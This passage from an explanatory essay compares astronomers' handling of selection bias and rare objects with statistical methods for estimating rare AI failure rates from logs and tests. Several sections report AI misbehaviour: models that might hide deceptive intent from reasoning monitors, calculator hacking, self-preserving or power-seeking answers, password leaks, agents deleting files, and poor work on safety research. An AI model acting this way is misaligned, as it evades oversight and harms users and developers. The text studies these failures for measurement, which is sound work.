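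Supernova astronomers worry about a different sort of false alarm. Their distances depend on type Ia supernovae, but some of the explosions they record are core-collapse supernovae, which mark the deaths of massive stars and make poor standard candles. A spectrum usually settles the type. Without one, analysts have a program estimate the probability P that a supernova is type Ia from how its light rose and faded. They then take its apparent distance into account:

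P(Ia | distance) = P × D_Ia / [P × D_Ia + (1 − P) × D_CC].

D_Ia is the probability of the measured distance for a type Ia supernova at that redshift, and D_CC is the same for a core-collapse supernova. Suppose the program assigns a 90% probability to type Ia, but the measured distance is 20 times as probable for a core-collapse supernova. The combined probability of a type Ia is then 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 20), or 31%. Analysts keep the supernova but give it about 31% of its normal weight.

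The survey's main supernova paper, *The Dark Energy Survey* (2024), handled 1,829 supernovae this way. After the adjustment, 75 had uncertainties above one magnitude and so hardly affected the result. *Evaluating Cosmological Biases using Photometric Redshifts for Type Ia Supernova Cosmology* (2024) cites a prediction that under 1.5% of the final sample would be the wrong type. That prediction depends on simulated core-collapse supernovae, which may not resemble real ones closely enough. Popovic and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with two other classifiers, with an older set of simulations, and with core-collapse supernovae that the survey had observed.

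### Fifteen thousand lenses in 68 million sources

Strong gravitational lenses, which make a galaxy behind them appear as arcs, a ring or several images, are about as rare as many AI failures. In November 2026 Lines, Holloway and colleagues published *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) A*, a search for these lenses among 68 million sources observed by the Euclid telescope. They found 15,072 high-confidence candidates, or 22 per 100,000, and graded 6,073 as A, "sure", and 8,999 as B, "probable".

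Five neural networks scored all 68 million images. Nearly 7,000 volunteers looked at the 220,000 most promising, and 67 experts graded the roughly 30,000 that remained, about 0.04% of the total. To find out what the earlier stages had missed, the team also showed the volunteers 50,000 images picked at random, regardless of their network scores, and showed the experts random samples of the images the volunteers had seen.

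From these samples, Lines and colleagues estimate that the search found 81% (+9/−17 percentage points) of the grade A lenses but only 43% of grades A and B together. Astronomers call the share of lenses found completeness, which is the same as a detector's sensitivity. Much of the loss came from a shortage of experts, which forced the team to set the threshold for expert inspection so high that it excluded thousands of probable lenses.

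Lenses are so rare that the number the networks missed is very uncertain. *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) B* (Holloway, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the networks rejected about 60 million sources, including 49,876 of the randomly selected ones. None of these was a grade A lens. But each represents about 1,200 rejected sources, so a single grade A lens among them would have implied more than a thousand missed. The networks could have missed no grade A lenses or over 5,000.

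These estimates assume the experts' grades are correct, so they leave out lenses the experts would have missed. To measure those misses, the team inserted simulated lenses. Volunteers and experts together recovered fewer than 20% of those with faint arcs, whose signal was less than about ten times the noise. The team inserted the simulated lenses only after the networks' stage, because networks respond to them quite differently from real ones. Testing a log search with invented failures is likely to run into the same problem. A model asked to write examples of deception may write obvious ones, and a detector that catches nearly all of them may catch far fewer real cases.

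As a third check, the team compared its results with lenses that other surveys had already reported, and found that the search had recovered 290 of 303 "sure" ones, or 96%. Lines and colleagues treat that as an upper limit because earlier surveys mostly found bright, wide lenses that are easy to see, which is Malmquist bias again, now in the test set. A detector tested on AI failures that made the news would seem more reliable than it is for the same reason.

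To check purity, the share of candidates that really are lenses, the team fitted a physical lens model to each one. Nightingale, Vincken and colleagues (2026), in *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) C*, report that in only 7 of the 6,073 grade A cases did inspectors agree that the model cast doubt on whether the object was a lens. That is encouraging, but the inspectors reached no agreement on another 1,032, and a good fit doesn't prove that a candidate is a lens. Spectra are better evidence, because the two galaxies in a real lens have different redshifts, but few candidates have spectra yet. Among 12 that astronomers followed up, one grade A candidate showed signs of not being a lens.

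The total, 8 lenses per square degree of sky, is close to the 11 that an earlier forecast predicted. Lines and colleagues call this largely a coincidence. The forecast assumed the search would find many small, faint lenses, but the real search found larger and brighter ones. A forecast of an AI failure rate could also match the logs and still be wrong about which failures occur.

### Thirty failures in a million turns

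Suppose a log holds one million turns and 30 of them contain a serious failure. A detector flags 80% of real failures (its sensitivity) and 0.1% of harmless turns (its false-alarm rate). It will flag 24 of the 30 failures and about 1,000 of the 999,970 harmless turns, so 2.3% of the flagged turns are failures. An evaluator who treated the share of flagged turns as the failure rate would report 102 failures per 100,000 turns instead of 3.

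A formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 corrects for both kinds of error. If θ is the true failure rate, r the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, the flagged share is rθ + f(1 − θ). Solving for θ gives

θ = (flagged share − f) / (r − f).

Here that is (0.001024 − 0.001)/(0.8 − 0.001), or 30 per million, as it should be. But the evaluator has to know f almost exactly:

| False-alarm rate the evaluator assumes | Estimated failures per million turns |
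|---|---|
| 0.098% | 55 |
| 0.100% (correct) | 30 |
| 0.102% | 5 |
| 0.104% | −20 |

An error of two thousandths of a percentage point in the false-alarm rate nearly doubles the estimate. Sensitivity matters much less, since assuming 70% instead of 80% raises the estimate only from 30 to 34.

To measure f with a standard error of 2% of its value, people would have to check about 2.5 million harmless turns, enough to find about 2,500 false alarms. Even if the evaluator knew f exactly, chance would make the number of false alarms vary by about 32, so the estimate would be 30 plus or minus 40. A log of 100 million turns would reduce that to 30 plus or minus 4 per million. But if the evaluator assumed f was 0.098%, the estimate from the larger log would still be about 55 per million, with a misleadingly small margin of error.

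A stricter detector can give a better estimate even though it misses more failures. Suppose it catches half of the failures and flags one harmless turn in 100,000. It then flags 15 failures and 10 harmless turns. The corrected estimate is 30 plus or minus 10, and a 2% error in f hardly changes it.

The evaluator could also have people read the 1,024 flagged turns. If they make no mistakes, they will find 24 real failures, and dividing by the detector's sensitivity of 0.8 gives an estimated total of 30. This estimate depends mainly on the sensitivity, which is hard to measure because the six missed failures are scattered among nearly a million unflagged turns. A random sample of 50,000 unflagged turns would contain an average of 0.3 failures. The evaluator would therefore have to estimate the sensitivity by testing the detector on artificial failures or by comparing what two independent detectors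 find.

Williams and colleagues found self-harm content in 3.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 turns. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 27,000 would produce that rate even if there were no real cases. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had already validated, but acknowledge that these may be imperfect. Comparing their forecasts with the measured rates can't reveal such an error, because the same graders produced both.

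They also audited real GPT-5.4 conversations for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had yet described, and found none. They expected the audit to detect misbehaviour at rates down to about 0.003%, the same 30 per million as in the example. The evidence for this sensitivity is thin. It consists of one past success in detecting calculator hacking, which GPT-5.4 did at more than ten times that rate.

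### Sampling the turns that look risky

People can't label a million turns a day, and a small random sample would contain hardly any failures. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest deals with a similar problem. The company wants to know what share of the views on its site go to posts that break its rules. Each day it draws a sample in which widely seen posts, and posts that an existing safety model rates as risky, have a better chance of selection. A language model labels the sample, and each post then counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection:

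estimated share = Σ (views × label / p) / Σ (views / p).

The label is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and p is the probability of drawing the post. Dividing the label by p is the same correction astronomers make when they divide by the selection function, except that Pinterest knows its selection function because it chose it. If the safety model gets worse at identifying risky posts, the estimate becomes noisier but stays right on average.

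"On average" can mislead when failures are very rare. Suppose a risk score puts 24 of the 30 failures among the riskiest 10,000 turns, and the evaluator labels a tenth of those turns and one in 1,000 of the rest. That is only about 2,000 labels. The evaluator will typically find two or three of the 24 failures, each counting for ten. The other six are spread over 990,000 turns, and the sample will include one of them about once in 170 attempts, when it will count for 1,000. Over many attempts the estimates average 30, but almost all of them leave those six out. (Evaluators can apply the same idea when sampling a model's outputs instead of its logs.)

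Weighting doesn't remove false alarms either. A labeller with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about one of the 990 low-risk turns in that sample, and weighting would count that mistake as 1,000 failures. Pinterest tests its labelling model on posts that its policy experts have labelled, and sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers. Dobi and colleagues give the Rogan–Gladen formula as an option, but prefer to leave the published figure uncorrected and monitor r and f for changes.

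Pinterest reports that its model's accuracy is within about 3% of human reviewers'. Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model detects rare failures, since a labeller that never flagged anything would be 99.997% accurate on the log with 30 failures in a million turns. Pinterest keeps its actual rates confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much false alarms affect those rates.

### What the logs leave out

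All these corrections assume that the failure is in the log. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic through the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their products. Most of their analysis also left out the coding agent Codex. They describe their rates as most representative of the remaining filtered traffic.

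The selection function is zero for every turn excluded from the log. Suppose the log contains 60% of turns, with 3 failures per 100,000 logged turns. The overall rate is also 3 per 100,000 if the excluded 40% fail at the same rate, but 13.8 if they fail ten times as often. We could not tell which is true from a larger log with the same exclusions.

Failure rates may well be different in the conversations OpenAI excluded. People may choose a temporary chat because the subject is sensitive. A model that misreads long documents will do so mostly in conversations with attachments, and an agent that damages a company's systems is more likely to be working through a business account or the API. OpenAI excluded these conversations mainly for privacy and because of a technical limit in its software, so it may be able to fill some of the gaps. For example, a developer could ask a few business customers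 to let it measure failure rates in their records.

### Incidents that reach the news

Outsiders who can't see any logs often turn to public databases of AI incidents, which rely largely on news reports. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested one of these databases, the AI Incident Database, on driverless cars, for which better records exist. California requires companies testing driverless cars to report every collision within ten days, as well as the cars' annual mileage.

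Over the 85 months compared, the database recorded between zero and four driverless-car incidents a month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions a month. The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.123. Allowing for delays in news coverage raised it to at most 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

Abraham and colleagues also used each source to sort the months into six phases, such as "rare occurrence" and "rapid expansion". The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would give 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was therefore

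κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062,

where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance.

The two sources would have differed somewhat even with perfect reporting, because the database also includes some incidents outside California and some involving Teslas under human supervision. And any method of sorting months into six phases will work poorly when more than half of the months contain no incidents. But the weak correlation doesn't depend on the phases, and it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to read trends from such a database.

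Astronomers can correct a biased catalogue because they know, or can measure, how the bias works. The bias in news reports is harder to measure because an incident's chance of being covered depends on how dramatic it is and what else happened that week, and changes as the public gets used to a technology. The database was more useful when Abraham and colleagues read the reports themselves. Using the reports and their knowledge of the industry, they could identify when the companies Waymo and Cruise had expanded or stopped driving in California. This helped them understand changes in the number of cars on the road, but not how safe each car was.

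### Failures that leave no visible trace

A failure in the log can look exactly like ordinary behaviour. The detector will then flag it no more often than it flags harmless turns, so r equals f and the Rogan–Gladen formula divides zero by zero. In practice an evaluator wouldn't notice, because the 80% sensitivity would come from tests on failures that people can recognise. The estimate would stay at about 30 per million whether the log contained ten of these hidden failures or ten thousand.

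Deception is the clearest example, because a model that gives a wrong answer on purpose may write the same words as one that is mistaken. Williams and colleagues say that detecting deceptive or strategic behaviour often depends on the model's written reasoning revealing its intent. They think the reasoning generally does so today, but warn that future models may reason less legibly, skip important steps or learn to hide their intent. If that happens, the measured rate of deception could fall while the true rate rises.

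They also replayed public conversations and graded the replies with and without access to the model's reasoning. Their estimates for the misalignment categories were off by an average factor of 3.1 without the reasoning and 2.5 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. So outsiders who can't see a model's reasoning may still get useful estimates for those categories. But the test compared the estimates with rates from graders that had read the reasoning, so it didn't measure deception that the reasoning doesn't reveal.

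Other failures can't be seen in the transcript because the evidence lies outside it. Medical advice can read well and, a week later, harm the person who followed it. Insecure code can pass every test in the session and let in an intruder the next year. A grader that makes the same factual mistake as the model will mark a false answer as correct, and so will human reviewers who believe it.

Euclid's astronomers have a similar blind spot. They relied on the telescope's visible-light camera for sharp images, so they miss any lens whose background galaxy is too distant or dusty to show up in visible light. Searching the same images more carefully won't help, but infrared images might. For an AI failure, the equivalent of infrared images might be a hospital's records, a later security audit or an experiment like the matched tasks that revealed GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research.

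## Estimating the rate of failures seen rarely or never

Some failures would be obvious in a log but are so rare that the log contains none. An evaluator can still put an upper limit on their rate. To estimate the rate more precisely, the evaluator has to infer it from things that can be observed. Cosmologists make this kind of inference with a theory, and seismologists with a pattern in past records. AI researchers have tried extrapolating from near misses and making failures artificially common.

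### What a clean log rules out

Suppose each turn has the same small probability p of a failure, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in N turns is then (1 − p)^N. The usual upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives N ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

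p ≈ 3/N.

If 700,000 turns pass without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 4.3 per million turns. If the true rate were higher, at least one failure would have occurred more than 95% of the time. But a rate of 4.3 per million would still mean 4,300 failures in a billion turns. If the detector misses half of all failures, the limit doubles to 8.6 per million.

The limit is also weaker if failures cluster. Suppose the 700,000 turns come from 100,000 conversations, and a failure depends on something all the turns in a conversation share, such as a faulty tool. The evaluator then has only 100,000 independent trials, and the limit is 3 per 100,000 conversations.

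The same arithmetic tells an evaluator how large a test needs to be. For the earlier example of a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance that it appears at least once in a test of a million is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000 = 9.5%.

For a 95% chance of seeing it once, the evaluator would need 30 million conversations.

### OpenAI's detection threshold

A failure that occurs only once may go unnoticed if nobody knows what to look for. Before looking at data from GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues preregistered a prediction that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur above a certain rate. They chose the rate so that their audit would almost certainly detect anything more common.

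They assumed that the audit would find any new kind of failure that appeared at least ten times in the sample. They also assumed that there were at most ten new kinds, and they accepted a 5% chance of missing any of them. Dividing the 5% equally leaves 0.5% for each kind, so the threshold θ is the rate at which

P(fewer than 10 occurrences in N turns) = 0.05/10 = 0.005.

With N at about 700,000, θ is about 29 per million (0.00286%). A failure at that rate would occur 20 times on average in a sample of this size, and fewer than ten times in only one sample in 200. This threshold is nearly seven times the limit of 4.3 per million for a failure that a detector can recognise on sight.

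Much rarer failures can still matter. GPT-5 produced extremist content in about one of every million turns, a rate OpenAI knew because it was already tracking that category. A new, equally rare kind of failure would appear less than once on average in 700,000 turns.

The calculation accounts for the chance that a failure appears fewer than ten times in the sample, but it assumes that the audit catches every failure that appears ten times or more (perfect recall). If the audit overlooked a fifth of those failures, the chance of missing any particular one would be at least 20% instead of 0.5%. A larger sample would not fix this unless the extra occurrences made the failure easier to notice.

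### Clusters too massive for the theory

Cosmologists can learn from a single rare object if their theory predicts how rare it should be. Their best example is the galaxy cluster, a collection of galaxies and dark matter held together by gravity. The most massive clusters grew from the densest spots in the early universe. ΛCDM predicts how uneven the early universe was and how quickly gravity amplified the unevenness, so it predicts how many clusters of each mass should exist at each redshift.

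The number falls very steeply with mass. A widely used formula, fitted to computer simulations, contains the factor

e^(−1.19/σ²),

where σ is the typical size of the density variations from which clusters of a given mass form. It is smaller for heavier clusters and for earlier times. When σ falls from 0.4 to 0.3, this factor shrinks about 325-fold. One cluster that is heavy enough and early enough could therefore be strong evidence against the theory.

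Mortonson, Hu and Huterer (2010), in *Simultaneous falsification of ΛCDM and quintessence with massive, distant clusters*, calculated how extreme it would have to be. Suppose the theory predicts an average of N̄ clusters over the whole sky above some mass and redshift. A survey covering a fraction f of the sky finds none of them with probability

P(none) = e^(−fN̄).

This is practically the same formula as for the clean log, but an evaluator who sees no failures uses it to reject rates that are too high, while a cosmologist who sees a cluster uses it to reject theories whose predicted rate is too low. For example, a survey of 300 square degrees covers 0.73% of the sky, so finding such a cluster in it would exclude, with 95% confidence, any theory that predicts fewer than 7.1 of them over the whole sky. Mortonson and colleagues adopted stricter criteria, under which a cluster would need about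 three times the mass typically expected in a survey of that size, and no cluster then known qualified.

A more recent example is the cluster XLSSC 122, at a redshift of about 2. According to *JWST Discovery of Strong Lensing from a Galaxy Cluster at Cosmic Noon* (2025), ΛCDM predicts 193 clusters at least that massive over the whole sky, and 0.12 in the area of the survey that found it. A survey of that area would find at least one about 11% of the time, so the discovery was lucky but doesn't contradict ΛCDM.

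Several earlier papers had reported clusters that seemed too massive for ΛCDM. Harrison and Hotchkiss (2012), in *A consistent approach to falsifying ΛCDM with rare galaxy clusters*, traced much of the conflict to a statistical mistake. The papers had calculated the chance of finding a cluster both heavier and more distant than the one observed. This left out equally surprising clusters, such as a slightly lighter one much farther away. Harrison and Hotchkiss simulated 100 universes that obeyed ΛCDM and compared them with a published curve that a cluster should cross in only 5% of cases. Far more than five clusters lay above it. When they included every equally rare cluster in the calculation, all the real clusters they checked were within 2σ of the prediction.

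An evaluator who sees a bizarre failure could easily repeat this mistake by calculating how unlikely that exact failure was and forgetting all the others that would have seemed equally bizarre.

Errors in measuring the clusters also matter more than usual. According to *Cosmological Parameters from Observations of Galaxy Clusters* (2011), an error of tens of per cent in a cluster's mass can change its probability by up to a factor of ten. These errors don't cancel, because light clusters greatly outnumber heavy ones, and so more light clusters are mistaken for heavy ones than the reverse. Astronomers call this Eddington bias, and it also affects mass estimates for the surprisingly massive early galaxies seen by the James Webb Space Telescope. Enríquez-Vargas, Rodríguez-Puebla and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical estimates of how massive galaxies can be in ΛCDM*, found that allowing for measurement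 errors lowers the inferred maximum mass by up to a factor of ten at redshifts above about 10. If an AI grader scores millions of replies for severity, the replies with the worst scores will likewise include many that the grader has overrated.

Gayoux and Corasaniti (2026), in *r-Largest Order Statistics for Galaxy Cluster Cosmology I*, write that tests based on the most massive clusters have generally found no significant disagreement with ΛCDM. But *The El Gordo galaxy cluster challenges ΛCDM for any plausible collision velocity* (2023) argues that one cluster does conflict with it. *An application of extreme value statistics to the most massive galaxy clusters* (2011) cautions more generally that very rare objects have to exist somewhere, and that nobody can tell from just one whether it is an unusual product of the accepted theory or a typical product of another.

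These tests are possible because ΛCDM predicts the rare, extreme end of the distribution from other measurements, such as those of the microwave background. Evaluators have no theory that predicts how many catastrophic failures a billion conversations should contain, so they can't infer much about the rate from a single catastrophe. If a billion conversations contain exactly one, the 95% confidence interval for the average number per billion runs from about 0.03 to 5.6.

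### Small earthquakes and large ones

Seismologists are in a position more like the evaluators'. They can't derive the frequency of great earthquakes from the physics of rock, but they have records of a great many small ones. The Gutenberg–Richter law summarises those records:

log₁₀ N = a − bM,

where N is the number of earthquakes of at least magnitude M in some region and period, a depends on how active the region is, and b is usually close to 1. With b = 1, each step up in magnitude makes earthquakes ten times rarer. A region with 1,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more in a decade should have about ten of magnitude 6 or more and one of magnitude 7 or more.

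The line can't continue forever, because a fault's size limits how large an earthquake it can produce. Seismologists can't tell from small earthquakes where the line ends, so they also need to know about the faults.

The mathematics of such extrapolations is called extreme value theory. Gayoux and Corasaniti use one of its main results, which holds for a wide range of distributions. In a large sample, the expected number of events above a high level m approaches

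τ(m) = [1 + ξ(m − μ)/s]^(−1/ξ).

Here μ sets the location of the tail, s its spread and ξ its shape. As ξ approaches zero, the formula becomes an exponential, e^(−(m − μ)/s). If ξ is positive, the tail follows a power law and shrinks more slowly. If ξ is negative, no event can exceed a certain maximum. The table shows the expected number of events for μ = 0 and s = 1.

| Shape of the tail | Above level 1 | Above level 3 | Above level 10 |
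|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded (ξ = −0.1) | 0.35 | 0.028 | 0 |
| Exponential (ξ = 0) | 0.37 | 0.050 | 0.000045 |
| Power law (ξ = 0.2) | 0.40 | 0.095 | 0.0041 |

The three tails are almost indistinguishable above level 1. Above level 10, the power law gives about 90 times as many events as the exponential, and the bounded tail gives none. An analyst with data only up to level 3 could fit any of them reasonably well, and the forecast for level 10 would depend mostly on which one the analyst chose.

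### Extrapolating from near misses

To extrapolate in this way, an evaluator needs the equivalent of small earthquakes. A record of whether each reply was harmful isn't enough, because it doesn't show how close the model came to complying when it refused. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query draws out the unwanted behaviour. A model's replies to the same query vary, so even a query that has so far produced only refusals usually has an elicitation probability above zero.

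They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities. They then assume that the tail of the scores is exponential. If S is the share of queries scoring above ψ, this means

log S = aψ + b,

with a negative slope a. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. The score that one query in n exceeds is the one for which S = 1/n, so

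ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

Converting ψ(n) back into a probability gives the forecast for the most dangerous of n queries.

Suppose, for example, that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, and a straight line in ψ means that every further tenfold increase in queries multiplies it by two thirds again. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have an elicitation probability of about 0.002, the worst of 100,000 about 0.017, and the worst of a million about 0.065. The evaluator would have forecast a query with about a 1 in 15 chance of eliciting the failure from a test in which no query had more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance.

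Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each substance and measured how likely Claude models were to give one particular harmful answer to each query. Using 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with a factor of about 250 for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The forecasts were within a factor of ten in 72% of cases, so some of the remaining errors must have been very large. With 900 test queries and a deployment of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

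The direction of the errors matters too, since an underestimate may lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

Measuring the probability of one fixed answer takes little compute, but a model can give the same dangerous information in many ways. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries and checked for a key piece of information. The average forecast error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. They also forecast whether some system prompt would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Where no prompt in the test set had made the unwanted answer more likely than not, the forecast probability was off by 0.14 on average.

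These forecasts span up to about three orders of magnitude, from 100 queries to 90,000. The team also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer among as many as 500,000 queries, but built those larger sets by drawing repeatedly from the same 100,000. Forecasting from a million test queries to a billion in deployment would also span three orders of magnitude, but nobody has checked a forecast at that scale. Going from 1,000 to a billion would span six. Jones and colleagues think their method could extend to such scales with only slightly more extrapolation. That seems optimistic, because a tail that looks straight over three orders of magnitude can still bend over the next three.

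### When the test set lacks the dangerous queries

The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as those in deployment, and it may fail even when they do. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, imagine that one prompt in a hundred million makes a chatbot likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, while ten billion prompts in deployment would contain about a hundred. If the ordinary prompts reveal nothing about the rare ones, no method of extrapolation can help. Similarly, small earthquakes on one fault reveal little about another that has been quiet since records began.

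Schwarzer and Niekum show mathematically that the forecast error has several sources. Random noise makes the forecast too high on average when the line is fitted to the top ten scores, which is consistent with Jones and colleagues' finding that most of their forecasts were overestimates. Any bend in the tail can make the forecast too high or too low. If the test set happens to lack a rare and dangerous kind of query, that omission always lowers the forecast.

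They then tried the method on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. For each prompt, they measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because the error was large, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude), although the deployment set was only eight times as large as the test set.

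This is more worrying than the errors Jones and colleagues reported, because the prompts came from real users. Jones and colleagues had a model write all the queries for a substance from the same instructions, which probably made them more alike than real prompts are. But an offensive first word is a mild, narrow failure, and other failures may have smoother tails.

Schwarzer and Niekum change the model so that the forecasts become accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast the second from the first, and train the model to reduce the forecast error. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret. The most effective attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 usually contained none and a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold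 on passwords the model had not seen in training, and made leaks much rarer. On the toxic prompts, a form of training that changed the model as little as possible reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

A model can also become more predictable by becoming worse. In one run without safeguards, the squared forecast error fell by almost 90%, but the highest probability of leaking a password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Schwarzer and Niekum's main method prevents this by using only adjustments that would lower a query's risk score. They trained models with at most 8 billion parameters and tested them only on the kinds of query used in training. The method may therefore help with rare queries that a developer already knows about, but there is no evidence yet that it helps with kinds of query nobody has thought of.

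### Making failures common and correcting for it

Another approach, called importance sampling, is to make the failure happen more often and then correct the estimated rate for the increase. The correction resembles Pinterest's, which weights each post by the inverse of its chance of selection.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply it to a model's replies. They make an unsafe version of the model by steering it, which means adding a fixed pattern to the numbers it computes internally. The pattern is the average difference between those numbers for unsafe and safe examples. They then sample k replies from the unsafe version and estimate the original model's probability of a harmful reply as

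(1/k) Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x).

For each reply x, h(x) is 1 if a judge considers it harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the probability that the original model writes x, and q(x) is the probability that the unsafe version does.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version does so once in five. Among 500 replies from the unsafe version, about 100 are harmful. If the original model was 2,000 times less likely than the unsafe version to write each of those 100, its estimated rate of harmful replies is (100/2,000)/500, or one in 10,000. An evaluator who sampled 500 replies from the original model instead would have only a 5% chance of seeing even one harmful reply.

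Angell and colleagues tested five openly available models on 313 harmful requests. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely reply, but it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them over 10,000 ordinary samples per request.

Small changes in wording had large effects. The probability that Qwen2.5-7B would give a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobia was 0.0002 for the original wording and 0.45 for the worst of 25 paraphrases. An evaluator who precisely measures the probability of a harmful answer for one wording may therefore learn little about the probability for other wordings of the same question.

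The smallest estimates are also hard to check. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated probability was five in a trillion, and nobody can draw enough ordinary samples to confirm that. Importance sampling is accurate on average only if the unsafe version can produce every harmful reply that the original can. Even then, if the unsafe version hardly ever produces some of those replies, a few hundred samples will probably leave them out and the estimate will be too low.

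*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu et al., 2026) applies importance sampling to the questions instead of the replies. "Five nines" means 99.999% accuracy, or one failure in 100,000. With simple random sampling, estimating a failure rate p with a standard error of ε takes about p/ε² samples. If p is 10⁻⁵ and ε is 10⁻⁶, that is about 10 million samples.

They found that failures cluster on particular inputs. They took school mathematics problems and varied the names and numbers to create about 100,000 versions of each. In one problem about coloured juggling balls, 82% of the failures by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. So they start with random versions, note which names and numbers occur in the failures, sample those more often, and repeat. At the end they weight each failure to correct for the uneven sampling. In the best case, this needed 156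 times fewer runs than random sampling to reach the same precision.

It also distinguished between models that an ordinary benchmark would have scored as nearly perfect. On one problem, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 0.061% of the time.

Despite the title, Kim and colleagues mostly measured failure rates between 0.01% and 0.1%, or three to four nines of reliability. They left out combinations of model and problem with too few failures to analyse. Until the search finds a first failure, there is no information to guide it towards some inputs over others, so for a failure that nobody has ever seen, it would be no better than random sampling.

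### Which methods need the model

Only the zero-event limit works from logs alone. All the others need at least the ability to run the model again.

| Method | What the evaluator needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-event limit | Logs and a detector | Failures rarer than about 3/N |
| Extrapolating elicitation probabilities (Jones and colleagues) | Many replies to each query, or the model's output probabilities | Kinds of query missing from the test set |
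| Sampling failure-prone inputs (Kim and colleagues) | Many queries to the model, and inputs whose normal frequency is known | Failures the search never finds |
| Sampling from an unsafe version (Angell and colleagues) | The model's weights (its internal numbers) | Failures the unsafe version rarely produces |
| Training for predictable failures (Schwarzer and Niekum) | The weights, and the ability to retrain the model | Kinds of query missing from training |

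A developer has both the logs and the model, so it can combine these methods. Williams and colleagues suggest that future work could replay a larger share of the recorded conversations most likely to cause trouble and then correct for the resulting bias. They add that this would not be enough if a new model's abilities created dangers that old conversations don't bring out.

Outsiders with access only to logs might still borrow the seismologists' approach by ranking failures by the damage they did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year of logs contained 1,000 sessions in which agents wrongly deleted at least ten files, 100 in which they deleted at least 100, and ten in which they deleted at least 1,000. If the same pattern held for larger deletions, about one session a year would lose at least 10,000 files, and about one every ten years would lose at least 100,000. This forecast would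 be reasonable if large deletions were bigger versions of small ones. But an agent that tidies a folder too eagerly may have little in common with one that wipes a company's database, and then even a very long record of small deletions would be a poor guide to large ones.

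## Simulated universes and simulated deployments

Cosmologists can't rerun the universe, but they can run a simulated one and check whether it produces the kind of data that telescopes record. This is called forward modelling, which means working from a theory to the data it should produce. OpenAI does something similar when it uses an unreleased model to replay old conversations.

### From a theory to a fake survey

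ΛCDM predicts statistics, such as how much more often than chance two galaxies lie 147 Mpc apart, rather than the position of any particular galaxy. A real survey covers only part of the sky and misses many of the galaxies there, so cosmologists can't easily calculate what the theory implies for the survey's catalogue. They make a mock catalogue instead, which is simulated survey data built from a known theory.

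Cosmological simulations begin with the early universe. ΛCDM predicts how uneven the matter was at each scale, and a computer fills a simulated box with random density variations of that strength. Different random numbers give a different universe that obeys the same theory.

Gravity then amplifies the unevenness. If a region is denser than average by a small fraction δ, the excess grows according to

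δ̈ + 2Hδ̇ = 4πGρ̄δ,

where each dot means a rate of change over time, G is the strength of gravity and ρ̄ is the average density of matter. The right-hand side is gravity pulling in more matter, and the term with H is the expansion slowing this down. In a flat universe of matter alone, δ grows in proportion to 1/(1 + z), so a region 1% denser than average at z = 99 would be 100% denser today. But the equation holds only while δ is small, and it fails long before a galaxy forms. Cosmologists therefore represent the matter by billions of particles, calculate the pull on each one, move them all a short way, and repeat until they reach the present.

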